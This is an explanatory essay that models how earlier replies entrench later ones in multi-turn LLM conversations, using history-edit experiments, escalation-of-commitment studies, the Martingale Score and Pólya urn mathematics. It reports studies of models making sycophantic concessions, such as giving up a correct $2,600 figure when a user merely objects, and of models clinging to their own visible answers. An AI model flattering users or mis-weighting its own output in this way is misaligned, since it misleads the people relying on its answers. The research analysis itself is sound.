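# Path dependence and lock-in as models of escalating commitment in multi-turn conversations

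## How a model's earlier replies shape its later ones

A process is path dependent when its later outcomes depend on the sequence of its earlier ones. Economists have used the idea to explain why a technology or technical standard can stay in use long after people have reason to prefer another. The idea may also apply to conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that guesses early what a user wants often keeps to that guess after the user has said something that does not fit it. It may also stick with a concession it made when the user objected, or with its own wrong answer. Whether path dependence explains this behaviour or only labels it depends on how a chat model produces its replies and on what else could produce the same transcripts.

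Suppose a user asks a chat model for a household budget spreadsheet and lists the rent and a few bills, without specifying a time period. The model returns a table with one column per month. Two messages later, the user mentions earning $600 every Friday and asks how much is left to spend before the next payday. The model adds a row that converts the weekly pay to a monthly figure. The user asks again, and the model adds a note, then a second sheet that divides the monthly totals by four. A table with one row per week would have answered the question directly, but the model keeps adding to the monthly one.

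### From fixed weights to a reply

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. Chatting with the model does not change them. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the network assigns "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

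A program then has to pick one token. Chat systems usually sample, which means they draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the likeliest one tends to produce generic, repetitive text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 leaves the four words almost equally likely. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. The program repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the reply.

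In the spreadsheet conversation, suppose the first column heading has a 0.7 probability of being "January" and a 0.2 probability of being "Week 1" (the figures are invented). One run in five would then open with a weekly table, though the user's request is the same in every run. Once the model has written "January" in the first column, "February" is close to certain for the second, so a chance choice of heading sets the table's layout before the first reply is complete.

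### How a reply becomes input

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The conversation history is all the earlier user messages and replies, which the model rereads before each new reply because it keeps no other record of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement and instructs developers to append each reply to the input of the next request. Both companies can also store the history for the developer, but the model still depends on it, and OpenAI still bills the earlier messages as input.

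Write U₁, U₂, U₃ for the user's messages and A₁, A₂, A₃ for the replies. The third reply is then a draw from

P(A₃ | U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, U₃),

the probability of each possible reply given everything before it. The weights fix the function P, which is the same at every turn. Only the text to the right of the bar grows, and part of that text is the model's own earlier output. So there is feedback, although the model has learned nothing in the sense of changing its weights. By the third turn of the spreadsheet conversation the input contains twelve month names, a row of monthly totals and perhaps a paragraph about monthly saving, all of which bear on what the model is likely to write next. If the user opens a new conversation with no stored notes from the old one, every trace of the monthly table is gone.

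A model may not see all of its earlier replies in full, because it can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), and some products shorten or summarise older turns in long conversations. Some messages also don't depend on the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations and classed 36.4% of users' messages as largely self-contained, so the model's earlier replies have little bearing on how it answers them.

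Because a conversation's history is only text, an experimenter can change it. Anthropic notes that a developer can write earlier replies for Claude. A history edit is an experiment that removes or replaces earlier replies and has the model answer again. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a large history edit on finished sharded conversations, in which a user reveals one fully specified task in pieces over several turns. They replaced every reply before the last with the single word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages alone, and had the same model write its final answer again. On tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded (50.9%), but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed (14.7%).

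Earlier replies carry useful work forward along with mistakes. In the spreadsheet conversation, the edit would delete the monthly layout and any correct sums the model still needed. Across all tasks and five models, the average gain from editing was small, 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers also change whenever a model is rerun, so some of the improvements and declines are noise. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing edited histories with plain reruns for one model, Qwen3-14B, on 40 conversations chosen from those that went badly. The edited histories scored 0.358 higher, too large a difference for rerunning alone to explain.

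### An assumption, a concession and a wrong answer

In the spreadsheet conversation, an early assumption persists. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tests almost exactly this situation. The first message of each test conversation can be read in more than one way, a later message settles which reading the user meant, and the researchers check the final answer for traces of the reading that no longer applies. In planning tasks, one failure they look for is a budget or scheduling assumption that remains after the clarification. They give coding tasks special weight because an early assumption there can affect the structure of the output as well as its wording. The same is true of a spreadsheet, where changing the word "monthly" in a heading takes a second, but the formulas beneath it all assume months.

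Huang and colleagues found the same thing in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. With the earlier reply in the history, the model copied a setting meant for UMAP into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. To see how common such cases are, they had a second model label 729 replies by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and it flagged 104 of them (14.3%). In the largest group, GPT-5.2 followed an assumption, narrative or task structure from an earlier reply instead of the user's current instruction. They then took 96 flagged replies from the three main groups, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the answers again. None of the 96 problems came back. Because the labels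 were uncertain, a few problems might have disappeared on a rerun with the original history, but it is unlikely that all of them would have. The length of the history is also a poor explanation, because the replacement text was just as long.

In one example, a model correctly converts $600 a week into $2,600 a month (52 weeks of pay divided by twelve). The user replies that this looks too high but gives no reason, and the model apologises and enters $2,400. This is a sycophantic concession, meaning that the model moves its stated view towards the user's without new evidence or argument to support the change. The user never raises the point again, yet ten messages later the model bases a savings plan on $2,400, which makes this a kept concession. A theory that explains why the model gave way may not explain why it kept using the wrong figure.

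The third case, a kept wrong answer, can occur without anyone objecting. The model multiplies $600 by four, enters $2,400 by its own mistake, and later reports a yearly income of $28,800 instead of the correct $31,200. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of influence from experiments on questions about videos. Deleting a model's earlier replies before its final answer raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and wrong earlier replies biased later answers. Deletion recovered only part of the accuracy the models had lost by working over several turns, so the earlier replies were only one cause of the loss.

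Text in the conversation history seems to disturb a model's later answers as well as reinforce them. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that placed a sentence before a factual question and measured how the answers changed. A false statement cut the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added sentence was the model's own earlier answer to the same question. If the model had only copied that answer, its accuracy would not have changed. An account of entrenchment that includes only reinforcement will therefore miss part of the effect of earlier replies.

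In all three versions of the conversation, an earlier assumption, stance or answer is observed to persist. Entrenchment is a neutral name for this tendency. We can call the monthly table entrenched without saying why it stayed or whether the model should have dropped it.

### Accumulated context and stated beliefs

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far a conversation's history can shift a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. They asked a model a question, had it take part in an activity that filled its context with text, and then asked the same question again. In one activity, two models debated a moral dilemma or a request that raised safety concerns. In another, the model read long political texts, of up to 80,000 words, before answering survey questions on subjects such as gun control. They measured the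 share of questions on which the model changed its choice between two opposed statements.

After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its answer on 54.7% of the questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 44.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9%. Reading alone had less effect, but Grok 4 still changed 27.2% of its answers, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. Chance in the sampling causes some change, but it probably accounts for little of GPT-5's 13.5%, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers when it did its own web research on the political topics. Geng and colleagues also set tasks in which the model had to choose an action, such as approving or denying entry at a border. The shifts in these actions grew as persuasion went on, whereas stated beliefs moved mostly in the early rounds.

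These results show that accumulated text can change what a model asserts without any change in its weights. They are weaker evidence for entrenchment than they appear to be, because the models moved away from their first answers. A model locked in to its opening position would have kept it through all ten rounds. The equivalent in the spreadsheet example is a user persuading the model to abandon the $2,600 figure. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the activity and did not test how long the new ones last.

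The word "beliefs" also needs some care. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Google's Gemma 3. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, and followed it through conversations in which the model makes odd claims, for example that it is conscious. The direction flipped on questions close to the conversation's topic, so that false answers registered as true, but it held on basic science. The flip also occurred when they replayed a script written by another model, but it was much weaker when similar material appeared as an explicit science-fiction story. They suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues. If so, a shifted answer may belong to the role and be only weak evidence of any settled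 view.

People often persist with a failing plan because they chose it, a pattern that psychologists call escalation of commitment. If a model reacts to a replayed script it never wrote much as it does to its own replies, text in the position of an earlier reply may be enough to make it persist, even though it chose nothing. Huang and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.2, given a history of filler, apologised for its "earlier replies", none of which it had produced.

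### Lock-in and the other candidates

Lock-in, one proposed cause of entrenchment, occurs when a process reaches a state it does not leave on its own, although other lasting states were possible at the start. It usually results from increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive the more often it has been chosen. The simplest mathematical model of this is the Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. In the spreadsheet example, lock-in would mean that the first table could have been weekly or monthly, that each monthly reply made the next more likely to be monthly, and that after enough of them the conversation would not have returned to weeks without outside help.

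The same transcript has at least four other explanations. The user saw the monthly table several times without objecting, and the model may be correctly treating that as some evidence that the table is acceptable. The model may have a short memory, so that each reply depends mainly on the exchange just before it and the table carries over from one reply to the next. It may tend to produce monthly budgets whatever the conversation contains. Or the user may keep pushing the model toward the table by asking for a small repair to it at every turn.

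When a model's first and last replies both contain a monthly table, the transcript alone can't be used to tell why. The model may have a fixed tendency to use months, it may be locked in by its first reply, it may be using the evidence correctly, or it may have a short memory and copy whatever came last. Replacing the first reply with a weekly table, keeping the user's messages, and letting the model continue might help separate these explanations. If the model drifts back to months, a fixed tendency is the more likely cause. If it stays with weeks, the first reply mattered, and the other three explanations remain possible.

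## Escalation of commitment and justified persistence

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing course because one chose it. If a person had built the monthly spreadsheet and kept patching it, many observers would suspect that the person was too proud to admit that weeks were the better choice. Unlike entrenchment, escalation is defined by its cause, so a transcript full of patches isn't enough to establish it without evidence that the earlier choice caused the persistence.

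### Staw's investment task

In a 1976 study called *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the organisational researcher Barry Staw devised a way to show escalation of commitment in people. Participants played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some studied the company's figures and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Other participants made only the second decision and learned that a predecessor had made the first. Staw also varied whether the chosen division had recovered or kept declining. To strengthen the feeling of responsibility, he had participants who made both decisions write their names on every page of the case materials.

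Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted this task for a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. In their summary of Staw's main result, people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first investment themselves and it had turned out badly.

The usual explanation is self-justification. According to the psychology paper *vicarious entrapment*, people want to think well of themselves, and news that their decision failed conflicts with that. Putting in more money offers a chance to prove the decision right. If this is the reason, taking away personal responsibility should reduce escalation, and several later experiments found that it does. But *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered replication of Staw's well-known experiment, found only "partial support" for his original result.

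### Sunk costs and lock-in

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to persist because of what one has already spent. Barkett and colleagues give the example of two friends with tickets to a basketball game several hours away. When a snowstorm hits, the friends are more inclined to make the dangerous drive if the tickets were expensive. Staw's design separates this effect from the effect of responsibility, because the company had already spent the same $10 million in both groups, but the groups differed in who was responsible for spending it.

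Barkett and colleagues also mention that economists call a similar tendency lock-in. Escalation comes from the motives or biases of whoever made the choice, whereas lock-in comes from feedback in the process, which affects anyone who takes it over. For example, an accountant might inherit a monthly spreadsheet, think it a mistake, and keep it because forty formulas now depend on it, which is lock-in without escalation. An executive who keeps funding a failing division out of pride has escalated, even if nothing in the process favours that division and a successor could easily drop it.

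An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations in a language model. Escalation predicts that the model will hold on to a choice more firmly when the choice is presented as its own than when it is presented as someone else's. Lock-in predicts that who made the choice will matter little, and that persistence will grow with the number of earlier replies that use the option.

### The investment task with a language model

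Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials in four studies, all on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. They began with Staw's comparison, with 500 trials for each combination. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that the model put into the division that received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | Division declined | Division recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
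| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model allocated money according to results, giving less after bad news. After bad news, it gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had not, the reverse of what Staw found in people. Responsibility may not explain even this small gap, because the high-responsibility prompt also included a warning that senior managers were watching the model's performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. That warning could have made its allocations more cautious.

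In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When the vice-president proposed putting more money into a declining division, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. The rates for the other plans were 5.6% for reinvesting after a recovery, 85.8% for switching after a recovery, and 12.6% for switching after a decline. These three are harder to interpret because Barkett and colleagues describe the score in some places as support for the plan and in others as support for escalation. If the rates measure agreement with the vice-president, the model opposed most plans to leave a failing division, although in the first study it had moved its own money out of one.

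The third study put two copies of the model in conversation. They exchanged three rounds of messages about an earlier investment that had gone badly and then decided on the next one. They escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one copy was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two were equals. This is the most interesting of the four results for a theory of conversations, because each message became input to the next, so feedback was possible. However, the reported averages are inconsistent. The average share of money going to Consumer Products is given as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which implies about 0.73 overall, but the reported overall average is 0.487. The study also had no condition in which a single model deliberated for equally long. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies much on the 99.2% figure.

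In the last study, the model made a single decision about how to divide $50 million. It played a vice-president who had championed a now-failing division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to that division. It gave the division 68.95% of the money on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this came from the past commitment, since the stock options alone would give such a character a reason to favour the division. The model had also only read a description of an earlier choice, rather than making one itself. So the study shows that a prompt can make a model act like a person who is escalating, even when the model has no earlier replies to influence it.

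### Whose decision was it?

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, isolated the effect of responsibility more cleanly. They described a past decision to a model, added evidence that it should have gone the other way, and asked how strongly the model intended to change it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each test paired a version that attributed the decision to the model with one that attributed it to an independent actor. They ran 1,000 pairs on each of 20 models, as part of a set of tests covering 30 biases.

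Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the attribution made no difference. A model that answered 90% for its own decision and 100% for the other actor's would score 0.10. GPT-4o averaged 0.12 on escalation, compared with 0.60 on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Escalation ranked 21st of 30 biases by average score across all the models. In a separate test of status-quo bias, the models tended on average to prefer change. These one-off decisions provide little evidence of a general reluctance to abandon a course.

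*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the same tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It reported the judgment biases together, so there is no separate figure for escalation. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

Malberg and colleagues told models that they had made an earlier decision, but the models had not actually made it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models make a first choice themselves and then choose again. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, which agreed with the first answer,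 opposed it, or was blank.

The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Opposing advice changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are noise, because the program drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities. But Kumaran and colleagues also computed the model's confidence directly from those probabilities, and a visible first answer raised it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though that answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

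Simple copying doesn't explain why the model keeps its answer more often when it can see it. On a much easier task, picking the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues presented the wrong answer as the model's own, and the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. The effect also doesn't depend on the model trusting the prompt over what it learned in training. It still appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, where the model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

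When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that a different language model had given the first answer, the effect vanished, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is close to a small-scale version of Staw's comparison, and here the model did favour its own choice. Lock-in through repeated text would not predict this difference, because the visible answer was the same in both versions.

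This still falls short of escalation of commitment, because the model had invested nothing and no course of action was failing. The model may not even need to have made a choice to stick with it. In the even-number task, it kept about a quarter of the planted answers, although it would never have picked them itself. Advice may have contributed, but the words "your original answer" could be enough to make the model keep some of them. GPT-5.2's apologies for filler it had never written, described in the previous section, are consistent with this.

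The self-justification account has a second difficulty here. A chooser who wants to have been right should play down criticism, and Gemma overreacted to it. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence after opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the correct size. In this example, a fall that large would leave its confidence at about 0.37, and it would switch answers. After agreeing advice, the changes were only about 1.1 times the correct size. With the answer visible, the changes after opposing advice were still about twice the correct size, once Kumaran and colleagues had allowed for the boost from seeing the answer. A single motive to defend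 past choices doesn't explain why the same model can keep its answer too readily when unchallenged and give it up too easily when challenged.

### When persistence is correct

An investor who funds a failing division is ignoring bad news, but a chat model that keeps the monthly table may be treating the user's lack of complaint as evidence that months are fine, as the previous section noted. If so, it should be more confident in months at the fourth turn than at the first, and should require clearer evidence before rebuilding everything. On this view, much of what looks like entrenchment is inference about what the user wants.

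The objection is strong, but it only covers evidence that comes from the user. The model draws its first reply, A₁, from a distribution that depends on the user's message U₁ and the fixed weights, so A₁ by itself can't add any information about the user's wishes that was not already in U₁. It becomes useful once the user responds, because "add a row for my pay" means one thing after a monthly table and another with no table in view. Deleting the model's replies, as history edits do, therefore removes information about what the user has accepted. But if a model's confidence that the user meant months rose merely because it had written "January" three times, it would be counting its own output as evidence. Gemma's extra 0.21 of confidence was of this kind, since nobody had reacted to its first answer.

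An ordinary conversation history mixes the user's silence, which supports the table, with the model's repetition, which doesn't. We need a way to check whether growing confidence is more than the evidence warrants.

### The martingale test

Someone who expects, on average, to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. A sound reasoner's belief may therefore rise or fall with the next piece of evidence, but its expected value afterwards equals its value now. A process with this property is called a martingale.

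Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the user wants a monthly budget and 0.3 that the user wants a weekly one. It is about to read a message that may or may not mention a weekly payday. It thinks a user who wants months would mention one with probability 0.2, and a user who wants weeks with probability 0.6. The overall chance of a mention is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

A mention should lower the belief in months to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. No mention should raise it to 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82. Weighting each result by its chance gives

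0.32 × 0.44 + 0.68 × 0.82 ≈ 0.70,

which is where the model started.

In this example the belief rises 68% of the time, so a model that grew more confident in "monthly" in most conversations would not necessarily be biased. The falls are rarer but larger, so they balance the rises. Now suppose the model reacts too weakly to a mention and lowers its belief only to 0.60. The average belief becomes 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.82, or about 0.75. Anyone who knew the starting belief could predict an average rise of 0.05, so the model would fail the test.

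*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the idea to models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 coin flips and continued the series. The flips it makes up contain no information about the coin, so its average prediction for a much later flip should match its prediction for the next one. Most models passed this test when they made up 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more common with 100. Most models also failed a version with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with invented patient records.

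These models are old now, and the result matters mainly as history, but it showed that a model's predictions can drift as it conditions on its own output. Falck and colleagues' version of the test doesn't transfer directly to conversations because it assumes exchangeability, which means that a sequence's probability depends on how often each outcome occurred and not on the order. That holds for coin flips but not for conversations, where a correction means something different before the mistake than after it.

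### Measuring belief changes in reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested belief changes directly, without assuming exchangeability. They had models reason about a question and fitted a straight line to the results:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b + error.

Here b is the model's belief at the start of a reasoning step, from 0 to 1, and Δb is how much it changes. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a sound reasoner. A positive score means higher starting beliefs go with larger rises or smaller falls. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each point. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72.

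He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instruction on questions from three domains: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. With a score of 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.7 moves upward by about 0.04 more in a single step than one that starts at 0.3, and this difference can build up over many steps.

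By contrast, when two copies of a model debated forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Arguing the opposite side may counteract the drift, although debate scores were mostly positive in the other two domains.

He and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate in setups whose Martingale Scores were further from zero. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Setups with Martingale Scores near zero did slightly better than that, while those near 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation between setups, so a difference in model strength might explain both the entrenchment and the inaccuracy. They did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

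The results under one instruction cast doubt on what the score measures. Models instructed to stick to their initial view should have had the highest scores. This instruction did raise scores for most models on forecasts, but all three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning also occurred under it, in decisions about papers.

A model that weighs evidence correctly can also get a positive score if its opening beliefs are too cautious. In the budget example, suppose the model assigns a 0.7 probability that a user wants months, but 90% of such users do. Mentions of a weekly payday then appear in only 24% of conversations. A model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly to each message would finish at 0.73 on average, a predictable rise that corrects its starting belief. Written reasoning also often starts tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion, and a judge that rates expressed confidence could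 record that habit as entrenchment. Random errors in the judge's ratings are a less likely explanation because they lower the score. If the judge accidentally rates a starting belief too high, later ratings tend to show an apparent fall.

A violation shows that a model's belief changes are predictable, which they would not be if it started from well-calibrated beliefs and weighed the evidence correctly. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be a bias toward the model's own choice, feedback from its own text or an overly cautious opening estimate. He and colleagues also studied reasoning without new outside evidence, whereas a user's messages provide such evidence. To apply the test to the spreadsheet conversation, an experimenter would need many users whose real preferences are known and would have to measure the model's belief before and after each message.

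Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model is not entrenched. A model whose belief stayed at 0.7 whatever the user wrote would be completely entrenched, but it would score exactly zero because it would have no belief changes to predict. The share of one colour in a Pólya urn is also a martingale, so it would pass even though the early draws affect the share it settles on.

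## Urn processes and increasing returns

The original Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. According to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007), George Pólya introduced it partly to model the spread of infectious disease. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate most of the urn's behaviour exactly.

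### One red ball and one black ball

If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After n reds in a row, n + 1 of the n + 2 balls are red, so the chance that the next draw is red is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten reds it is 11/12. This is increasing returns in its simplest form.

One might expect a single colour to take over, but that does not happen. The chance of drawing red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of black, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The draws are exchangeable: any sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

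k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

whatever the order. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After ten draws, for instance, the eleven possible counts of red are equally likely. In the long run the share of red settles down, and the value it settles at has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A final share near 0.9 is as likely as one near 0.5. Pemantle notes that researchers in several fields have rediscovered this random limit, and that economists often call it "lock-in", though at any share between 0 and 1 both colours keep coming up.

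A short calculation shows why the share of red is a martingale. Suppose R of the N balls are red. The next draw is red with probability R/N, which makes the share (R + 1)/(N + 1), and otherwise the share becomes R/(N + 1). The average of the two is

(R/N) × (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − R/N) × R/(N + 1) = R/N,

which is the present share. The expected final share therefore always equals the current one.

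We can therefore calculate exactly how much a single draw matters. The urn holds k + 2 balls after draw k. If that draw had been red instead of black, one more of those balls would be red, so the current share of red balls, and therefore the expected final share, would be higher by 1/(k + 2). The difference is 1/3 at the first draw and 1/12 at the tenth.

The first draw can matter more than the tenth even though the order of the draws makes no difference. Changing one black draw to red in a finished record changes the count by one, wherever the draw occurs. An early draw has a larger effect only when the later draws are made again after the change, because it then affects all of them. The same distinction applies to history edits, where changing an early reply in a finished transcript is a different experiment from changing it and having the model rewrite everything that followed.

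### A hidden coin with the same record

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, point out that the Pólya urn produces sequences with exactly the same probabilities as repeated flips of a coin whose chance of heads was chosen once, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and kept secret. The coin has no feedback, so early heads are correlated with later heads only because both depend on the same hidden bias. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the general version, in which urns with other starting contents correspond to other distributions of the bias.

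We can't tell from transcripts alone, however many we have, whether an urn or a hidden coin produced them, but we can tell by intervening. Replacing the first black ball with a red one affects later draws from an urn, whereas changing the first recorded flip of a coin has no effect on later flips. In the spreadsheet example, users differ in how strongly their first messages suggest months, and this hidden variation could make conversations look reinforced when they are not. Running one user's messages many times removes that variation.

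The equivalence also suggests why a language model might behave like an urn. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and has seen r heads in n flips should give the next head a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is the urn's rule. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that controlled studies of prompting use this rule as the ideal when evaluating trained networks. A model that had learned the rule perfectly and treated its own sampled flips as data would be a Pólya urn. It would pass the martingale test, yet separate runs would end at different shares of heads. Falck and colleagues created this kind of loop in their coin experiment, where models continued a series of flips. Good prediction is therefore enough to produce reinforcement once a model's samples enter its input.

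### Urn functions

In a Pólya urn, the probability that the next ball added is red equals the current share of red balls. An urn function f allows any other rule by setting that probability to f(x) when the share is x. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* that if f is continuous, the share always settles at a fixed point, where f(x) = x and the graph of f meets the diagonal.

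With n balls in the urn, the expected change in the share at the next step is

(f(x) − x) / (n + 1).

The share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and to fall where it is below. If the curve crosses the diagonal with a slope of less than 1, it is above the diagonal just to the left of the crossing and below it just to the right, so a share that strays in either direction tends to come back. If the slope is greater than 1, the positions are reversed and small departures grow. Hill and colleagues proved that, when f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive chance of settling at a fixed point with slope below 1 and no chance of settling at one with slope above 1. Under Pólya's rule the curve is the diagonal itself, so there is no drift anywhere and where the share ends up depends only on chance.

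The n + 1 in the formula makes each step smaller as the urn fills, which is why the early steps matter. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of these systems. They typically have several possible long-run outcomes, and early random fluctuations select one.

For example, in a market with two products, each new customer might ask three randomly chosen earlier customers which product they bought, then follow the majority with probability p and otherwise buy the other product. Franchini's review gives the slope at an even split as 3(2p − 1)/2. If p is 0.8, the slope is 0.9 and the market returns to an even split. If p is 0.9, the slope is 1.2, the even split is unstable, and either product can settle at about 85% of the market. Neither gains a monopoly, because some customers always go against the majority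 of their sample.

An urn function can also rise with x without producing a lasting advantage. Franchini describes experiments by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt in which a less appealing option started with an artificial lead in popularity and lost it. The option's popularity attracted people, but too few to maintain its share.

A small change to the urn's rule can change the long-run result. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. Pemantle explains that the share of red then always tends to one half, however lopsided it becomes at first. The slope of the corresponding urn function is 999/1,001, just below 1, so the approach is very slow. Franchini's formula for its speed implies that the urn would have to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to halve the expected distance from an even split. The limit theorems describe a process that goes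 on forever, and in a conversation that ends after twenty turns, nobody could distinguish this slow approach from a permanent lead.

### Squared feedback and monopoly

Suppose the chance of each colour is proportional to the square of its count. With two red balls and one black, red now has a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3. If the first draw is red, the chance that every later draw is also red is

4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … = 2π / sinh(π) ≈ 0.54,

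where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This is a special case of a product that Franchini gives for one colour winning every later draw. For the ordinary Pólya urn the product is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × …, which equals 2/(m + 2) after m further draws and shrinks to zero. So with squared feedback, the first colour drawn is more likely than not to win every later draw, while with linear feedback the other colour is certain to come up again.

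The reason is how quickly the losing colour's chances decline. During an unbroken run of reds, black's chances in the ordinary urn are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. With squared feedback they are 1/5, 1/10, 1/17 and so on, and their sum is finite. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) states the general condition. Let F(j) be the weight of a colour that has j balls. If the sum of 1/F(j) over all j is finite, one colour is certain to receive every draw from some point on, and if the sum is infinite, the probability of this is zero.

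When each colour's weight is its count raised to a power p, one colour takes over completely if p > 1, but the shares tend to one half if p < 1, so reinforcement alone does not give monopoly. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes a further possibility for p between 1/2 and 1, in which one colour eventually stays in the lead forever even though its share tends to one half.

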